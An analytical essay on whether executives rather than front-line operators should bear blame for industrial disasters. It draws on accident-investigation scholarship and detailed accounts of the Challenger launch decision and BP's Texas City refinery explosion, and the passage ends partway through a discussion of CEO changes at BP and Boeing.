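Investigators often don't look first at executives, however much control executives have. Dekker and Nyce (2013), in *There is safety in power, or power in safety*, quote two scholars who explain why. The sociologist Charles Perrow wrote in 1984 that formal investigations usually begin by assuming that the operator failed, and end if they can attribute the accident to the operator. Blaming the design would mean expensive shutdowns and refits, and blaming management would threaten the people in charge. Blaming operators changes nothing except for some advice about better training. Scott Sagan, who studied the safety of nuclear weapons, added ten years later that powerful organisations' interpretations of an accident often prevail.

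Dekker and Nyce discuss two crashes of Boeing 737s. The manufacturer's representatives insisted that the pilots had pushed the wrong rudder pedal after something flipped the aircraft upside down. A unit controlling the rudder turned out to need a very expensive repair, and after the repair this kind of crash never happened again. In another case, a court convicted a nurse of manslaughter over a fatal medication error. A doctor had written an ambiguous, unsigned order, which disappeared a few days after the death.

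Dekker and Nyce object to this account because it treats power as something that people own and use on others. They see power as a process that works in every direction, through procedures, relationships and accepted ways of establishing facts. A nurse, for example, can influence a doctor by changing the tone of a message or threatening to file an incident report. They suggest that operators get the blame mainly because causes are easier to demonstrate close to the accident in time and space, which can happen even when nobody is protecting themselves.

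In the 737 crashes, the pilot's foot and the rudder unit were in the same aircraft at the same moment, so distance cannot explain why the manufacturer preferred to blame the pilot. The cost of repairing the rudder unit can explain it. Distance probably does explain part of the wider tendency to blame operators rather than executives, since an investigator can read a pilot's inputs from a flight recorder but has no such record of a budget meeting. In either case, a lack of evidence against executives is only weak evidence that they did nothing wrong.

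Perrow's reasoning can also apply to a chief executive. A board has power over the chief executive and may find it convenient to present a disaster as one person's failure. Blaming only the chief executive protects the board and the owners, just as blaming only the operator protects managers.

Companies' procedures for making blame fairer have a similar weakness, because under Reason's idea of a just culture, managers decide which acts deserve punishment. Dekker told PSNet that hospitals became keener on such procedures after systems thinking had shifted liability onto the organisation. He mentions a study of American hospitals in which doctors typically found the outcomes just and nurses found them unjust. He thinks the important question is who judges, and wants an operating-theatre nurse on any panel that judges a surgeon. By the same reasoning, a board judging a chief executive should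 give a say to people who worked under that executive's budget.

Hudson, Vuijk and colleagues complain in *Meeting Expectations* (2008) that just-culture procedures hardly apply to managers. Under the model that many oil and gas companies used, workers could be punished, but managers only had to correct faults in the system once somebody had found them. Workers on one offshore installation called the model "Seven ways to get yourself sacked". BP's refinery at Texas City had adopted a "Just Culture" policy and stepped up punishment before an explosion there killed 15 workers in 2005.

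Hudson and colleagues argue that managers often share responsibility when workers break rules. In a study of North Sea staff, four factors, including poor planning of the work, explained 64% of the variation in how much rule-breaking people reported. Another study found that most violations by railway shunters were attempts to get the job done. Hudson and colleagues say that if rule-breaking is routine, managers either knew and condoned it or did not know, "in which case what form of management are they providing?" They want both the worker and the managers above to face consequences.

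The choice they offer is too stark, because a manager can look carefully and still miss something, especially when workers have a motive to hide it. Their paper is also mostly about supervisors and line managers. Anyone applying its argument to a chief executive would have to explain what someone so far from the work ought to have known.

### The problem of many hands

In *Designing Responsibility*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (2017) describes the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to an organisation's decisions that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. If the public blames individuals, it may punish people who could not have prevented the harm. Blaming only the organisation treats all its members as equally guilty or equally innocent, whatever each of them did.

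Thompson thinks people give up on individual responsibility too early. By the ordinary standard he applies, a person is responsible for an outcome if something they did or failed to do was a cause of it and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Ignorance excuses only when it is neither deliberate nor negligent. An oil executive who did not foresee that a particular drilling team would skip a particular procedure can still be responsible if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable, for example because the company strongly rewarded crews for finishing fast.

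An executive can be at fault for a decision without being at fault for the whole disaster that followed. Perhaps nobody at BP was responsible for all the environmental damage from the Deepwater Horizon spill, but it may be possible to say who failed to take the usual precautions in drilling the well. Thompson accepts that even when everyone has received their share of blame, the damage will be out of proportion to what any of them did. People who want a culprit tend to blame one person for the entire disaster, and people who object to that sometimes excuse the decision as well.

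Thompson's main example of an inquiry that avoided naming individuals is the commission on the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001. One of its chairs later said that a list of bad actors "would have blown the commission apart". The commission instead blamed problems such as a "failure of imagination", and wrote that "information was not shared" without saying who had failed to share it. Thompson objects that nobody could use this to decide which jobs to redesign. He thinks investigators must find out who made which decisions and what else those people could realistically have done, because otherwise they cannot tell an individual's mistake from a fault in the structure. He does not insist on publishing names or punishing anyone.

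This is a good answer to Dekker's claim that blame prevents learning, because it separates finding out who made a decision from punishing them. The separation is hard to maintain in practice because, as Thompson concedes, an inquiry can hardly criticise how somebody did a senior job without revealing who held it.

### "Systemic failure" as a shield

Other critics think that senior managers benefit from vague explanations. In the doctoral thesis *Identifying and enabling core management competencies and compliance factors*, Maher (2004) alleges that organisations "routinely" escape responsibility for preventable deaths by claiming to have systemic management problems, while their senior managers hide behind the company's separate legal identity. Maher wants criminal sanctions for senior managers who prove incompetent. The thesis analyses official inquiry reports on five accidents, which is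 enough to show which management skills were missing in those cases but not how often organisations escape responsibility.

The charge is still plausible. After the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, a court fined Railtrack's successor, and no executive stood trial. This does not prove that any executive was hiding from responsibility, since prosecutors had said they had too little evidence against any individual, but the outcome would have looked the same if one had been.

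Systems thinkers make the excuse easier when they confuse explaining an accident with judging who is responsible for it. *Balancing Accountability and Learning*, a chapter of *Behind Human Error* by Dekker and several colleagues, states, "The source of accidents is the system, not its component parts." This is useful advice for an investigator who would otherwise look no further than the pilot. But a company that repeats it after a disaster has not said who set up the system or who will change it.

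Karimova and LeMay (2026) argue in *When no one is responsible* that many failures blamed on individual leaders are really structural. In what they call "accountability decoupling", organisations spread decisions across committees, procedures, technologies and outside partners until it becomes unclear who must answer for the consequences. But they conclude that leaders who want accountability must reshape these arrangements themselves, starting by tracing how decisions flow and where accountability disappears. Their argument shows that one can blame a structure for a failure and still expect something of the people with the power to change it. The article draws together earlier research and does not show that its practical advice works.

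Taking responsibility in public can also protect a leader. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, describes a ritual in which a leader accepts full responsibility, suffers little for it, and so cuts short the search for what went wrong. A resignation could have the same effect if the inquiry ended with it. People who think leaders bear a special responsibility should therefore not be satisfied with a resignation until the leader's decisions have been explained.

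### Would anyone else have done the same?

The substitution test is a standard way for investigators to assess whether an operator deserves blame. Neil Johnston devised it, and Reason (1997) recommends it in *Engineering a Safety Culture*. The investigator imagines replacing the person with someone in the same line of work with comparable qualifications and experience, then asks whether the replacement would probably have behaved any differently, given how events unfolded and how they looked at the time. If the answer is "probably not", Johnston says, blame only hides faults in the system and punishes one of its victims. Reason suggests also asking the person's colleagues whether they could be sure they wouldn't have done the same thing.

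Suppose a chief executive cuts maintenance and a plant later explodes. The investigator asks what other competent chief executives would have done with the same finances, board and warnings. If most would have refused to cut maintenance, this executive's judgment was unusually bad, and a replacement might well do better. If nearly all would have cut it, the explanation lies with those who gave them reason to, such as a board that set the profit target, owners who demanded it or competitors who had already made the same saving. Dismissing the executive would then leave the successor with the same reasons to cut.

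The test is harder to apply to executives than to pilots. An airline can put several crews in a simulator and see what they do, but nobody can run a budget round again with a different chief executive. Also, if a board recruits only people who promise to cut costs, every likely successor will cut them, but this may reflect the board's preferences more than what a competent person would do.

The test does not settle whether the executive is excused. Thompson discusses the excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have", which is common in organisations because their members are often interchangeable. If one person may use it, so may every possible replacement, and then nobody is responsible. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it, assuming nobody else was ready to do the same.

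A defender of executives can reply that their responsibility passes to the board rather than vanishing, just as a pilot's passes to the airline. That is often right, and the board should have to answer for the disaster. But by the same argument, the board can pass responsibility to the owners, and the owners can pass it to the market, which nobody can hold accountable.

The substitution test works as an excuse when shared behaviour is evidence of a shared inability. If competent pilots all misread the same display, this suggests that reading it correctly was more than anyone could reasonably expect of a pilot. The test works much less well for deliberate decisions that people had weeks to consider. Even if competent executives would all make the same cut, they could have chosen otherwise, and their agreement may reflect low standards across the industry.

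By the same reasoning, some workers who deliberately break a rule because everybody else does probably deserve criticism. But a railway shunter who takes a short cut to keep to the timetable usually cannot change the timetable or hire more shunters. The executive often can, so the argument from authority has to be used alongside the substitution test.

Executives may answer that they had no choice. Thompson compares them to Aristotle's sea captain, who must either throw the cargo overboard or let the ship sink. The captain still chose between the alternatives he was given, so a fair judgment has to specify which alternatives were realistic. Before the financial crisis, investment banks pressed the ratings agencies relentlessly for high ratings on mortgage securities, and this business brought in nearly half of Moody's revenue in the year before the collapse. The agencies could still have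 lowered the ratings sooner than they did. An executive under pressure to cut maintenance could look for savings elsewhere, close a site or put the risk to the board in writing. If the board then insists on the cut, it takes on much of the fault.

An executive who did what any successor would have done is not a bad apple and deserves less blame than one whose decision was unusually reckless, but may still deserve some.

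Tests written for front-line staff can also excuse executives by accident. EPUT, an NHS trust in Essex, released a decision guide that advises against singling a person out if there were no agreed protocols or accepted practice for what they did. That is fair to a nurse, but few executives have a protocol for how far they may cut a maintenance budget, so the same test would excuse almost all of them.

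### A worked example

A hypothetical budget cut shows why it is better to judge the risk a leader accepted than to call the leader the cause of an accident. Suppose a company runs five hazardous sites, each with a 1% chance of a major accident every year. The chief executive cuts maintenance, which raises the chance at each site to 1.5%. Assume that the sites are independent and that the risk then stays the same.

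Ten years at five sites makes 50 site-years. Without the cut, the chance of at least one accident in that time is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. With the cut it is 1 − 0.985⁵⁰, or about 53%. The same calculation for shorter periods gives these figures:

| Period | Chance of at least one accident without the cut | Chance with the cut |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 14% | 20% |
| 5 years | 22% | 31% |
| 10 years | 39% | 53% |

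Suppose an accident happens in the eighth year. The company could expect 0.5 accidents per decade without the cut and 0.75 with it, so the cut accounts for 0.25 of the 0.75, or one accident in three. The other two would have happened anyway, so an inquiry that always named the cut as the cause would be wrong two times out of three. If the inquiry named the cut only when it was more likely than not to be the cause, it would clear the executive every time, even though the cut does cause extra accidents.

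Details of the accident can change these odds. If a pump failed after missing an inspection because of the cut, the odds are much higher than one in three. They are lower if the pump was new and had just passed an inspection. Without such details, the investigator faces one of Reason's doubts about remote causes, which is that they are present whether or not an accident happens.

Judging executives by accidents alone would also pick out many of the wrong people. If the chief executives of 100 companies made the cut and those of 100 otherwise identical companies did not, about 53 companies in the first group and 39 in the second would have an accident within ten years. Blaming the chief executive after every accident would mean blaming 39 who had not made the cut and overlooking 47 who had made it but were lucky.

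Each of the 100 executives who made the cut accepted the same risk of 0.025 extra accidents a year across the five sites, or one every 40 years on average. An inquiry can ask whether the executive requested an estimate of this risk, how many people an accident would probably kill, what the company did with the savings and whether it could have saved the money more safely. These questions also matter under Reason's account of the law, which defines recklessness as taking a deliberate and unjustifiable risk. Whether a risk is justifiable depends on how likely the harm is and how valuable the activity is. Negligence means failing to foresee and avoid harm that a reasonable and prudent person would have foreseen and avoided. An executive who knew the figures and made the cut only to meet a quarterly target might be reckless, and one who never asked for them might be negligent.

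The answer could also favour the executive. Suppose the savings went to a sixth site and reduced its yearly risk from 5% to 2%. The combined yearly risk at the other five sites rose by 2.5 percentage points, but the sixth site's fell by 3, so the company as a whole became slightly safer. After an explosion at one of the five, investigators who looked only at that site would find a cut in maintenance and might miss the reason for it.

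The example also shows how easily an executive could come to think that the cut was harmless. The chance of five years without an accident is 69% with the cut and 78% without it. An executive who at first thought the cut was equally likely to have raised the risk to 1.5% or left it at 1% should still think, after five years without an accident, that there is about a 47% chance it raised the risk. Hudson and colleagues say that people who have broken a rule for years without an accident may genuinely believe that the risk is low, which makes it hard to call them reckless. Executives could say the same about a cut, but they can pay someone to work out how weak the evidence from five years without an accident is.

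The threat of dismissal after an accident would also do little to deter executives. If a bonus depends on profit over three years, the cut raises the chance of an accident during that time by only about six percentage points. Most executives who made the cut would collect the bonus without an accident.

Real companies rarely know whether a risk is 1% or 1.5%, and an executive who wants to make a cut may find someone to supply a low estimate. Judging the risk an executive accepted therefore means examining who produced the estimate, what they left out and whether anyone without a stake in the saving checked it. That is easier when the company makes the decision than years later, after an explosion. An accident still gives the public good reason to demand an explanation from the executive, but if nobody asks until then, most such decisions will go unexamined. Hopkins similarly argues that shareholders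 who call boards to account only after a major accident will seldom do so, because such accidents are rare within any one company.

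## What accident investigations found when they reached the top

To judge executives by the risk they accepted, investigators need to know what the executives decided, who had warned them and what else they could have done. Unusually full records of this exist for two disasters, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 and the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005.

### The Challenger launch decision

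Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Cold weather had stiffened the rubber O-rings sealing a joint in one of the solid rocket boosters, and hot gas burned through the joint. On a call the evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised NASA not to launch below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest previous shuttle launch. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, replied, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" Thiokol's managers asked for a break in the call, and one of them told the vice-president of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then agreed to recommend launching, without giving the engineers a vote.

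A presidential commission under William Rogers reported in June 1986. It called the launch decision flawed and found that Thiokol's managers had changed their position at Marshall's urging, against their own engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer. NASA was trying to reach 24 flights a year, and the commission thought the schedule had put pressure on everyone. It also found that Mulloy had placed a formal constraint on launches in 1985 because of O-ring damage, then waived it before every flight. Many commentators drew the harsher conclusion from the hearings that managers had known the seals were dangerous and had risked the crew's lives to stay on schedule.

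The sociologist Diane Vaughan (1996) began *The Challenger Launch Decision* expecting to write about misconduct, but changed her mind. The case for misconduct rested mainly on public testimony and the published report. Vaughan went through the archive behind them, which held more than 122,000 pages of NASA and contractor documents, as well as transcripts of the commission staff's interviews. She also interviewed some of the participants. Much of this material was routine paperwork from flight reviews in the years before the accident.

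Vaughan changed her view partly because she found that a waiver, which had sounded like a way of dodging a rule, was itself a formal NASA procedure that required an engineering justification. She traced the same sequence through one launch after another. Engineers found unexpected damage to a joint and formally recorded it as an increased risk. They analysed the damage, concluded that there was still a margin of safety, and formally accepted the risk. The shuttle then flew and came back. The original design had not allowed for any damage to the O-rings, but within about five years engineers had come to expect some. Vaughan calls this the "normalization of deviance".

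In Vaughan's account, even the call on the evening before the launch followed NASA's rules. NASA expected engineers to support a recommendation with numbers, and Thiokol's engineers could not quantify their worry. Their evidence also seemed inconsistent, because hot gas had leaked past the seals on the coldest flight, at 53°F, and on another at 75°F. Vaughan's explanation goes beyond local rationality because, in her view, the managers were also complying with standards that the whole organisation had gradually relaxed.

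### Culture or power

Charles Perrow disagreed, arguing in an afterword to the 1999 edition of his book *Normal Accidents* that the launch decision was an exercise of organisational power. "We miss a great deal when we substitute culture for power," he wrote. He relied on the evidence that Vaughan and the commission had already gathered, and gave most weight to the evening before the launch, when a customer pressured its supplier and the supplier's managers overruled their engineers.

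Vaughan has the better evidence about the years before the launch. Managers recorded the risk at every review and asked colleagues to sign the record, which people hiding a gamble do not usually do. Perrow is more convincing about the evening before the launch. Contractors normally had to show that the shuttle was safe to fly, but on that evening's call Thiokol's engineers had to prove that it was unsafe. Marshall could reverse the burden of proof because it was paying for the boosters. Managers can follow procedure and use power at the same time, so the two accounts conflict less than Perrow suggests.

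Vaughan thought that people far above Mulloy had made some of the most important decisions. Her 1997 article *The Trickle-Down Effect* argued that top NASA administrators and politicians had shaped the engineers' choices years earlier, by promising cheap, frequent flights to win approval for the shuttle and then running it on too little money. Blaming middle managers at Marshall drew attention away from the people at the top. Vaughan later worked for the board that investigated the 2003 loss of the shuttle Columbia. Its report said that past decisions by the White House, Congress and NASA headquarters had set the accident in motion, and that leaders are responsible for the conditions in which their subordinates succeed or fail.

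Vaughan's work therefore only partly supports critics of blaming executives. Her evidence largely clears Marshall's managers of knowingly trading lives for the schedule, but it does not clear the people who set the budget and the flight rate, and she never said it did. The Rogers commission's inquiry had stopped at a lower level. It found that the senior officials who approved the launch did not know Thiokol's engineers had objected.

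### Three reports on one refinery

*Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's report on Texas City, says that investigators followed the method of the Columbia inquiry and examined BP's management in London as well as the refinery. It also quotes the Columbia board's warning about inquiries that end by replacing or retraining the person closest to the failure.

On 23 March 2005, operators were restarting a unit that makes components for high-octane petrol. They pumped flammable liquid into a tower for more than three hours without draining any. A gauge showed the level below nine feet and falling when it had reached 158 feet. The liquid overflowed into a drum whose vent stack was open to the air, and shot out of the top. The vapour exploded, killing 15 contractors in and around temporary trailers and injuring another 180 people. The nearest trailer was 121 feet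 from the drum. The operators had worked 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row.

Three groups with different tasks reported on the company in early 2007. The Chemical Safety Board, an independent federal agency, investigated the cause of the explosion, interviewing 370 people and reviewing more than 30,000 documents.

BP set up and paid for the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) at the agency's urging. It is usually called the Baker panel after its chairman, former secretary of state James Baker. The panel studied safety at all five of BP's American refineries, but under its charter it was not to "seek to affix blame or apportion responsibility for any past event". One of its 11 members was Douglas Wiegmann, who co-designed the accident classification scheme that Dekker says shifts blame upwards.

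The third report was internal. Wilhelm Bonse-Geuking, a vice-president in BP's European refining business, led a team of BP executives and lawyers that had to decide which managers were accountable. BP meant to keep the Bonse report confidential, but a Texas judge ordered its release, according to EHS Today's *BP Report* (2007).

### What the reports found about budget cuts

BP inherited a refinery that had been short of money for years. Its previous owner, Amoco, merged with BP at the start of 1999. Total maintenance spending fell by 41% between 1992 and 1999, and capital spending by 84% between 1992 and 2000. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board then describes two further rounds of cuts under BP, which differ a good deal in what the people ordering them had been told:

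| | Cut announced in 1999 | Cut proposed in late 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Who set it | BP's group chief executive | BP's group refining leadership |
| Target | At least 25% off business units' cash costs between 1998 and 2001 | 25% off the 2005 budget |
| Warnings by then | Years of earlier cuts; the head of one refinery called the target unsafe | A 2002 study, a critical 2003 audit, and three major accidents with three deaths in 2004 |
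| Result at Texas City | Fixed costs fell by about 23% in a year | The refinery's head objected and won back less than half the cut |

The 2002 study had counted more than 80 releases of hydrocarbons in two years and expressed "serious concerns about the potential for a major site incident". It recommended spending $235 million more on maintenance, and executives in London saw it. That October, a follow-up report linked the refinery's poor condition directly to the fall in maintenance spending. The same month, BP's head of refining told the refineries that their finances were in "crisis mode". On 15 March 2005, eight days before the explosion, the refinery's own safety plan warned that the site would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months".

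Answering Reason's doubts about remote causes requires evidence of the steps that led from the decision to the explosion, and the Chemical Safety Board found some. After the 1999 cut, the refinery reduced the control board staff for that group of units from two people to one, and in 2003 it gave the remaining operator a third unit to run. The central training department shrank from 28 people to eight. In 2002 BP's engineers proposed connecting the drum to a flare, which burns off escaping vapour, but managers chose a cheaper option. When it released its report, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007) said that a flare would have prevented the accident or made it far less severe.

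Some of these steps began before BP arrived. Amoco replaced the drum with a similar one in 1997 instead of fitting a flare. In 1992, a federal safety regulator had cited a drum of the same kind as unsafe, but it withdrew the citation in a settlement. The cuts under BP increased the danger, but nobody can say how much of it would have remained without them.

The Baker panel describes the 25% target as a "challenge" that refineries were to meet without jeopardising the integrity of their plants. At least one senior manager told the panel that progress towards the target became a milestone in each refinery manager's performance contract. The panel had not seen the refineries' detailed budget requests and said it could not tell whether BP had ever intentionally withheld money from safety projects. BP's head of refining told the panel that he had never known the company to refuse money for a known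 safety problem. This seems to conflict with the Chemical Safety Board's finding that the head of Texas City asked for more money because of the plant's condition, and that group refining managers at first refused.

Managers who could have refused the target share responsibility for carrying it out, so it matters whether it was an order or a challenge. According to the Chemical Safety Board, the head of BP's refining and marketing business told colleagues in 1999 that it was more of a directive than a loose target. But the refinery head who thought it was unsafe refused to implement it in full. So the substitution test can be answered at least for refinery managers, because another person in a similar post behaved differently. There is no such comparison for the chief executive.

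Press accounts of the Bonse report contain less about money. According to the safety magazine ISHN, the team found that the refinery had not been properly maintained for some years before 2002, and blamed John Manzoni, the executive in charge of refining and marketing, for a "muddled" organisation.

### What the reports found about pay

BP's bonus scheme at Texas City based 50% of the total on cost categories and 10% on safety. The only safety measure in 2003 and 2004 was the recordable injury rate, which covers slips and falls but is a poor indicator of the risk of an explosion. It did not include deaths. Executives in London approved the payments. After a year in which three workers had died, the head of the refinery thanked supervisors for safety work that had persuaded the head of refining to raise everyone's bonus scores.

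According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the refinery kept a list of tasks needed to prevent fires and explosions, and until 2003 the share completed on time counted towards bonuses. BP then removed this measure from the bonus formula. Completion fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004, and the manager responsible for the list linked the fall to this change. Other things changed at the refinery in those years, including its budgets and several of its leaders, so the bonus may not explain the whole fall. The figures are still some of the best evidence in the case that a decision about pay, which no operator could have made, affected safety work.

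The Baker panel also looked at pay after the explosion. Chief executive John Browne's 2005 bonus was 40% smaller than the previous year's, although BP had just had its best financial year ever. The panel inferred that the board had penalised Browne at least partly for Texas City. Senior refining and marketing executives received bonuses on average 13% below those of their peers elsewhere in BP, but the panel thought this was too little information to conclude that BP had held them accountable. Neither EHS Today nor ISHN reports any finding about pay in the Bonse report.

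### Which managers they named

BP dismissed three hourly workers and three low-level supervisors over the explosion. The three reports all looked further up the company's hierarchy, but they stopped at different levels.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that neither BP's chief executive nor its board of directors had overseen safety effectively. It identified them by post, not by name. In the chief executive's favour, it also found that although BP's policy was for the head of each refinery to report to the chief executive on safety every year, staff merged these reports several times on the way up. The 2004 version that reached the chief executive described "real advancements" in safety performance across refining and marketing, but left out the three major accidents and three deaths at Texas City.

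Browne may therefore have known much less than the refining executives. But an executive is partly responsible for whether such reports can be trusted, and Browne already had a reason to check. In 2000, BP's refinery at Grangemouth in Scotland had a large fire and two other serious incidents, and Browne told staff that the company would learn from them. BP's inquiry found that managers there had "unofficially sacrificed" safety to cost reductions. The Chemical Safety Board concluded that BP's leaders never made sure the changes happened.

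The panel that named Browne had a charter forbidding it to assign blame. It noted his public passion about climate change and said that, "in hindsight", comparable commitment to preventing fires and explosions would probably have made the refineries safer. It also wrote that BP's own idea of accountability ran from the chief executive down to the supervisors in the unit, and that such accountability was "not tantamount to fault". This is the earlier distinction between having to answer for a harm and being to blame for it.

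The Bonse team sorted managers into four tiers, and EHS Today lists the four people in the highest:

- Mike Hoffman, the group vice-president for refining and marketing
- Pat Gower, the regional vice-president for American refining
- Don Parus, the refinery manager
- Willie Willis, who managed the part of the refinery where the explosion happened

The team said these four had "failed to perform their management accountabilities in significant ways" and urged BP to end their employment on fair terms. The Washington Times (2007) reported that by early May 2007 Hoffman had resigned and the other three still worked for the company.

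Manzoni, the member of BP's main board responsible for Texas City according to The Independent, was only in the second tier. The team wrote that Manzoni's conduct had not contributed to the root causes, but it was "not simply hindsight" to say Manzoni should have done more about the risks long before. It also fully agreed with the six dismissals and said serious mistakes by the unit's staff were at the root of the explosion.

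There are good reasons to be cautious about the Bonse team's judgment of who was responsible. BP's own executives and lawyers were judging their colleagues while the company was facing lawsuits. Bonse-Geuking later testified that the final draft had been toned down, according to *BP Explosion Report 'Toned Down'* (2007), a summary by Oil Change International, which campaigns against the oil industry. Of the three groups, only the Bonse team recommended that managers lose their jobs, and none of those managers were on the main board. This fits Perrow's remark that investigators tend to avoid threatening the people in charge.

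Browne left BP two days before the report became public, after admitting that he had lied to a judge in an unrelated case. Brookings' *Mayday in the Gulf* recounts that Tony Hayward had replaced him as chief executive by the time BP's well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out in 2010.

### Hopkins on Texas City

In *Failure to Learn* (2008), Andrew Hopkins argued that BP already had the lessons it needed, from Grangemouth and from disasters at other companies, but failed to use them mainly because of how it was organised. BP had left safety largely to its separate businesses, and its bonuses directed managers' attention to costs and minor injuries. Engineers who understood the risk of explosions had little influence over the people who controlled the money.

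The Chemical Safety Board's evidence supports Hopkins on this. Before its merger with BP, Amoco had a central group for preventing fires and explosions, which reported to a senior vice-president. BP broke up the group, which saved money. Hopkins was not entirely independent of the Board, since he had advised it during its investigation and its report relies on his earlier work.

Hopkins also criticised BP's top leaders, largely for not seeking out bad news. This is consistent with explaining the disaster by the company's structure, because executives chose that structure after the merger, could see from Grangemouth that it was working badly, and had the authority to change it.

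### Decisions and character

The evidence from Texas City supports many findings about executives' decisions, but very few about their characters. For example, BP's refining leaders proposed a 25% budget cut for 2005 after a study and an audit had described the refinery as being in poor condition. They proposed it in a year when three people died there. When the head of the refinery objected, they kept more than half of the cut. The refinery had made over $1 billion in 2004, more than any other BP refinery, so they could hardly have claimed a lack of money. Anyone with the documents can check these statements, and someone who respects the executives can accept them.

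Calling the executives greedy or indifferent to workers' deaths would add a motive that the documents do not establish, and it fits badly with what they did. In 2004 the refinery spent heavily on a programme in which staff watched one another work, and recorded 48,000 safety observations. BP's executives considered intervening further at Texas City, but decided against it because injury rates had improved. They did care about safety, but they were relying on injury rates, which could not warn them of an explosion.

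That mistake is easier to excuse in 1999 than in 2004. By 2004, three BP safety engineers, one of them from Texas City, had published an article explaining that injury figures were a poor guide to the risk of a major accident. At a meeting of BP's refining leaders that September, a presentation put Texas City in the high-risk category. The fair criticism of the refining leaders is that they kept relying on injury figures as their main measure after being told these were misleading.

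A finding like this shows a successor what to do differently. The Baker panel's remark about Browne's passion is harder to use, because nobody can measure how much passion would have been enough.

Vaughan's work on Challenger undermined a claim about managers' motives, that they had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives, but it did not refute the commission's finding that the decision to launch was flawed.

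Ordinary decisions can also be open to criticism. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, BP's executives cut spending without assessing the effect on safety. Federal rules did not require such an assessment, but guidance from the chemical industry's trade association recommended one for policy changes. The agency's report cites a 2002 survey in which only 44% of American chemical companies had review procedures that covered organisational change. So BP's executives were probably no worse than many of their peers on this point, and the agency responded by asking for a rule that would bind every company.

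### The companies that had no disaster

Investigators chose both cases because something terrible had happened, so they never examined the organisations that made similar decisions without a disaster. More documentation of these two cases would not fix that weakness.

Challenger shows how misleading it can be to look only at cases where something went wrong. On the evening before the launch, the argument about temperature focused on flights with damaged O-rings. Some had been cold and others warm, so temperature did not seem to matter much. The effect of cold became obvious only when the Rogers commission later included the flights without damage. Three of the 20 flights launched at 66°F or above (15%) had O-ring damage, as did all four colder flights.

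An inquiry could overstate or understate the danger of budget cuts. If it finds cuts before every disaster, that may be because cuts are dangerous or because nearly every company makes them. In the earlier example, no investigator would have visited the 47 companies that cut maintenance and were lucky.

The Texas City reports contain a few comparisons, and not all of them suggest that budget cuts caused the explosion. Industry figures showed that Texas City was spending more on maintenance in 2004 than refineries of similar size and complexity, so its managers aimed to cut that spending by 25%. The Baker panel observed that the refineries with the most reliable equipment often don't spend the most. BP challenged all five of its American refineries to cut their budgets for 2005. The panel found serious weaknesses at each of them, but workers at Cherry Point, in Washington state, mostly did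 not think that production or cost came before safety. At Texas City, the liquid in the tower had risen above the range of the gauge in more than three-quarters of startups over five years without an explosion.

None of this clears BP, because a refinery in such poor condition probably needed more maintenance than its competitors did, so BP may have spent too little even though it spent more than they did. But it does mean that we can't tell from this case how much a 25% cut raises the chance of an explosion.

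The warnings raise a similar problem. A written prediction that someone will probably die at a site within 18 months looks damning after 15 deaths, but safety managers at other refineries may have made equally alarming predictions to win bigger budgets and been wrong. The Texas City warnings deserve more weight than such predictions because they were specific, they came from several sources, and 23 workers had died there in the previous 30 years. To find out how often such warnings come true, someone would have to search the files of refineries without explosions as thoroughly as the Chemical Safety Board searched BP's, and those refineries have little reason to allow it.

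## Whether changing the leader changes safety

If removing people leaves dangerous conditions in place, a company that replaces its chief executive after a disaster should remain about as dangerous as before. BP and Boeing both changed chief executive after fatal accidents, and each had another serious accident within about four years of the change. But at the aluminium company Alcoa, injuries fell steeply under chief executive Paul O'Neill. Three companies are too few to show whether changing the leader changes safety, but economists have compared thousands of other executives, and some of their studies measure injuries directly.

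### BP from Browne to Hayward

Tony Hayward took over from John Browne as BP's chief executive in May 2007, two years after the Texas City explosion. On 20 April 2010, a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig and killed 11 people. Two senior BP executives were on board to give the crew a safety award, according to Brookings. BP had broken federal regulations while drilling the well, hurried to close it, and ignored final test results showing a bad seal. A federal judge later found the company grossly negligent.

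Hayward resigned in late July, but Brookings attributes this to a series of public blunders, such as calling the amount of oil "tiny" compared with the size of the ocean. Browne had left because of an unrelated court case. BP's board therefore never clearly dismissed a chief executive for decisions about safety, which makes BP a poor test of what such a dismissal achieves.

The Houston columnist Loren Steffy blamed much of the Gulf disaster on the cost-cutting that Browne began after becoming chief executive in 1995. *One year on*, Woudhuysen's review of Steffy's book, reports that BP had about 300 business units by the time it completed its big mergers in 2000, each with its own profit and loss account. The heads of these units had financial targets, and anyone who met one could quickly move to another post. A manager who expects to leave soon has little reason to worry about what skipped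 maintenance will do in five years. Woudhuysen gives the Texas City death toll as 21 instead of 15, so the review's other details need some caution, but the Chemical Safety Board and Hopkins also described a company that left safety largely to its separate businesses.

If Steffy is right, Hayward's arrival made too little difference, as critics of blaming executives would predict, but Browne had changed the company a great deal. Browne had shaped it for 12 years, and Hayward had run it for less than three when the well blew out. A successor's failure to make a company safer is weak evidence that chief executives don't matter, because the predecessor's influence may persist for years.

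The blowout also happened in a different part of BP from the explosion, so it is weak evidence of whether the refineries had become safer. Woudhuysen mentions three more deaths at Texas City in the years after 2005. The refinery had averaged one death every 16 months over the previous three decades, and three deaths in five or six years are too few to distinguish an improvement from luck.

### Boeing from Muilenburg to Ortberg

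Boeing's board removed its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, in December 2019, after two crashes of its 737 MAX had killed 346 people. David Calhoun took over the next month. In January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight because workers had not refitted the bolts that hold it in place. Nobody died. Kelly Ortberg replaced Calhoun that August.

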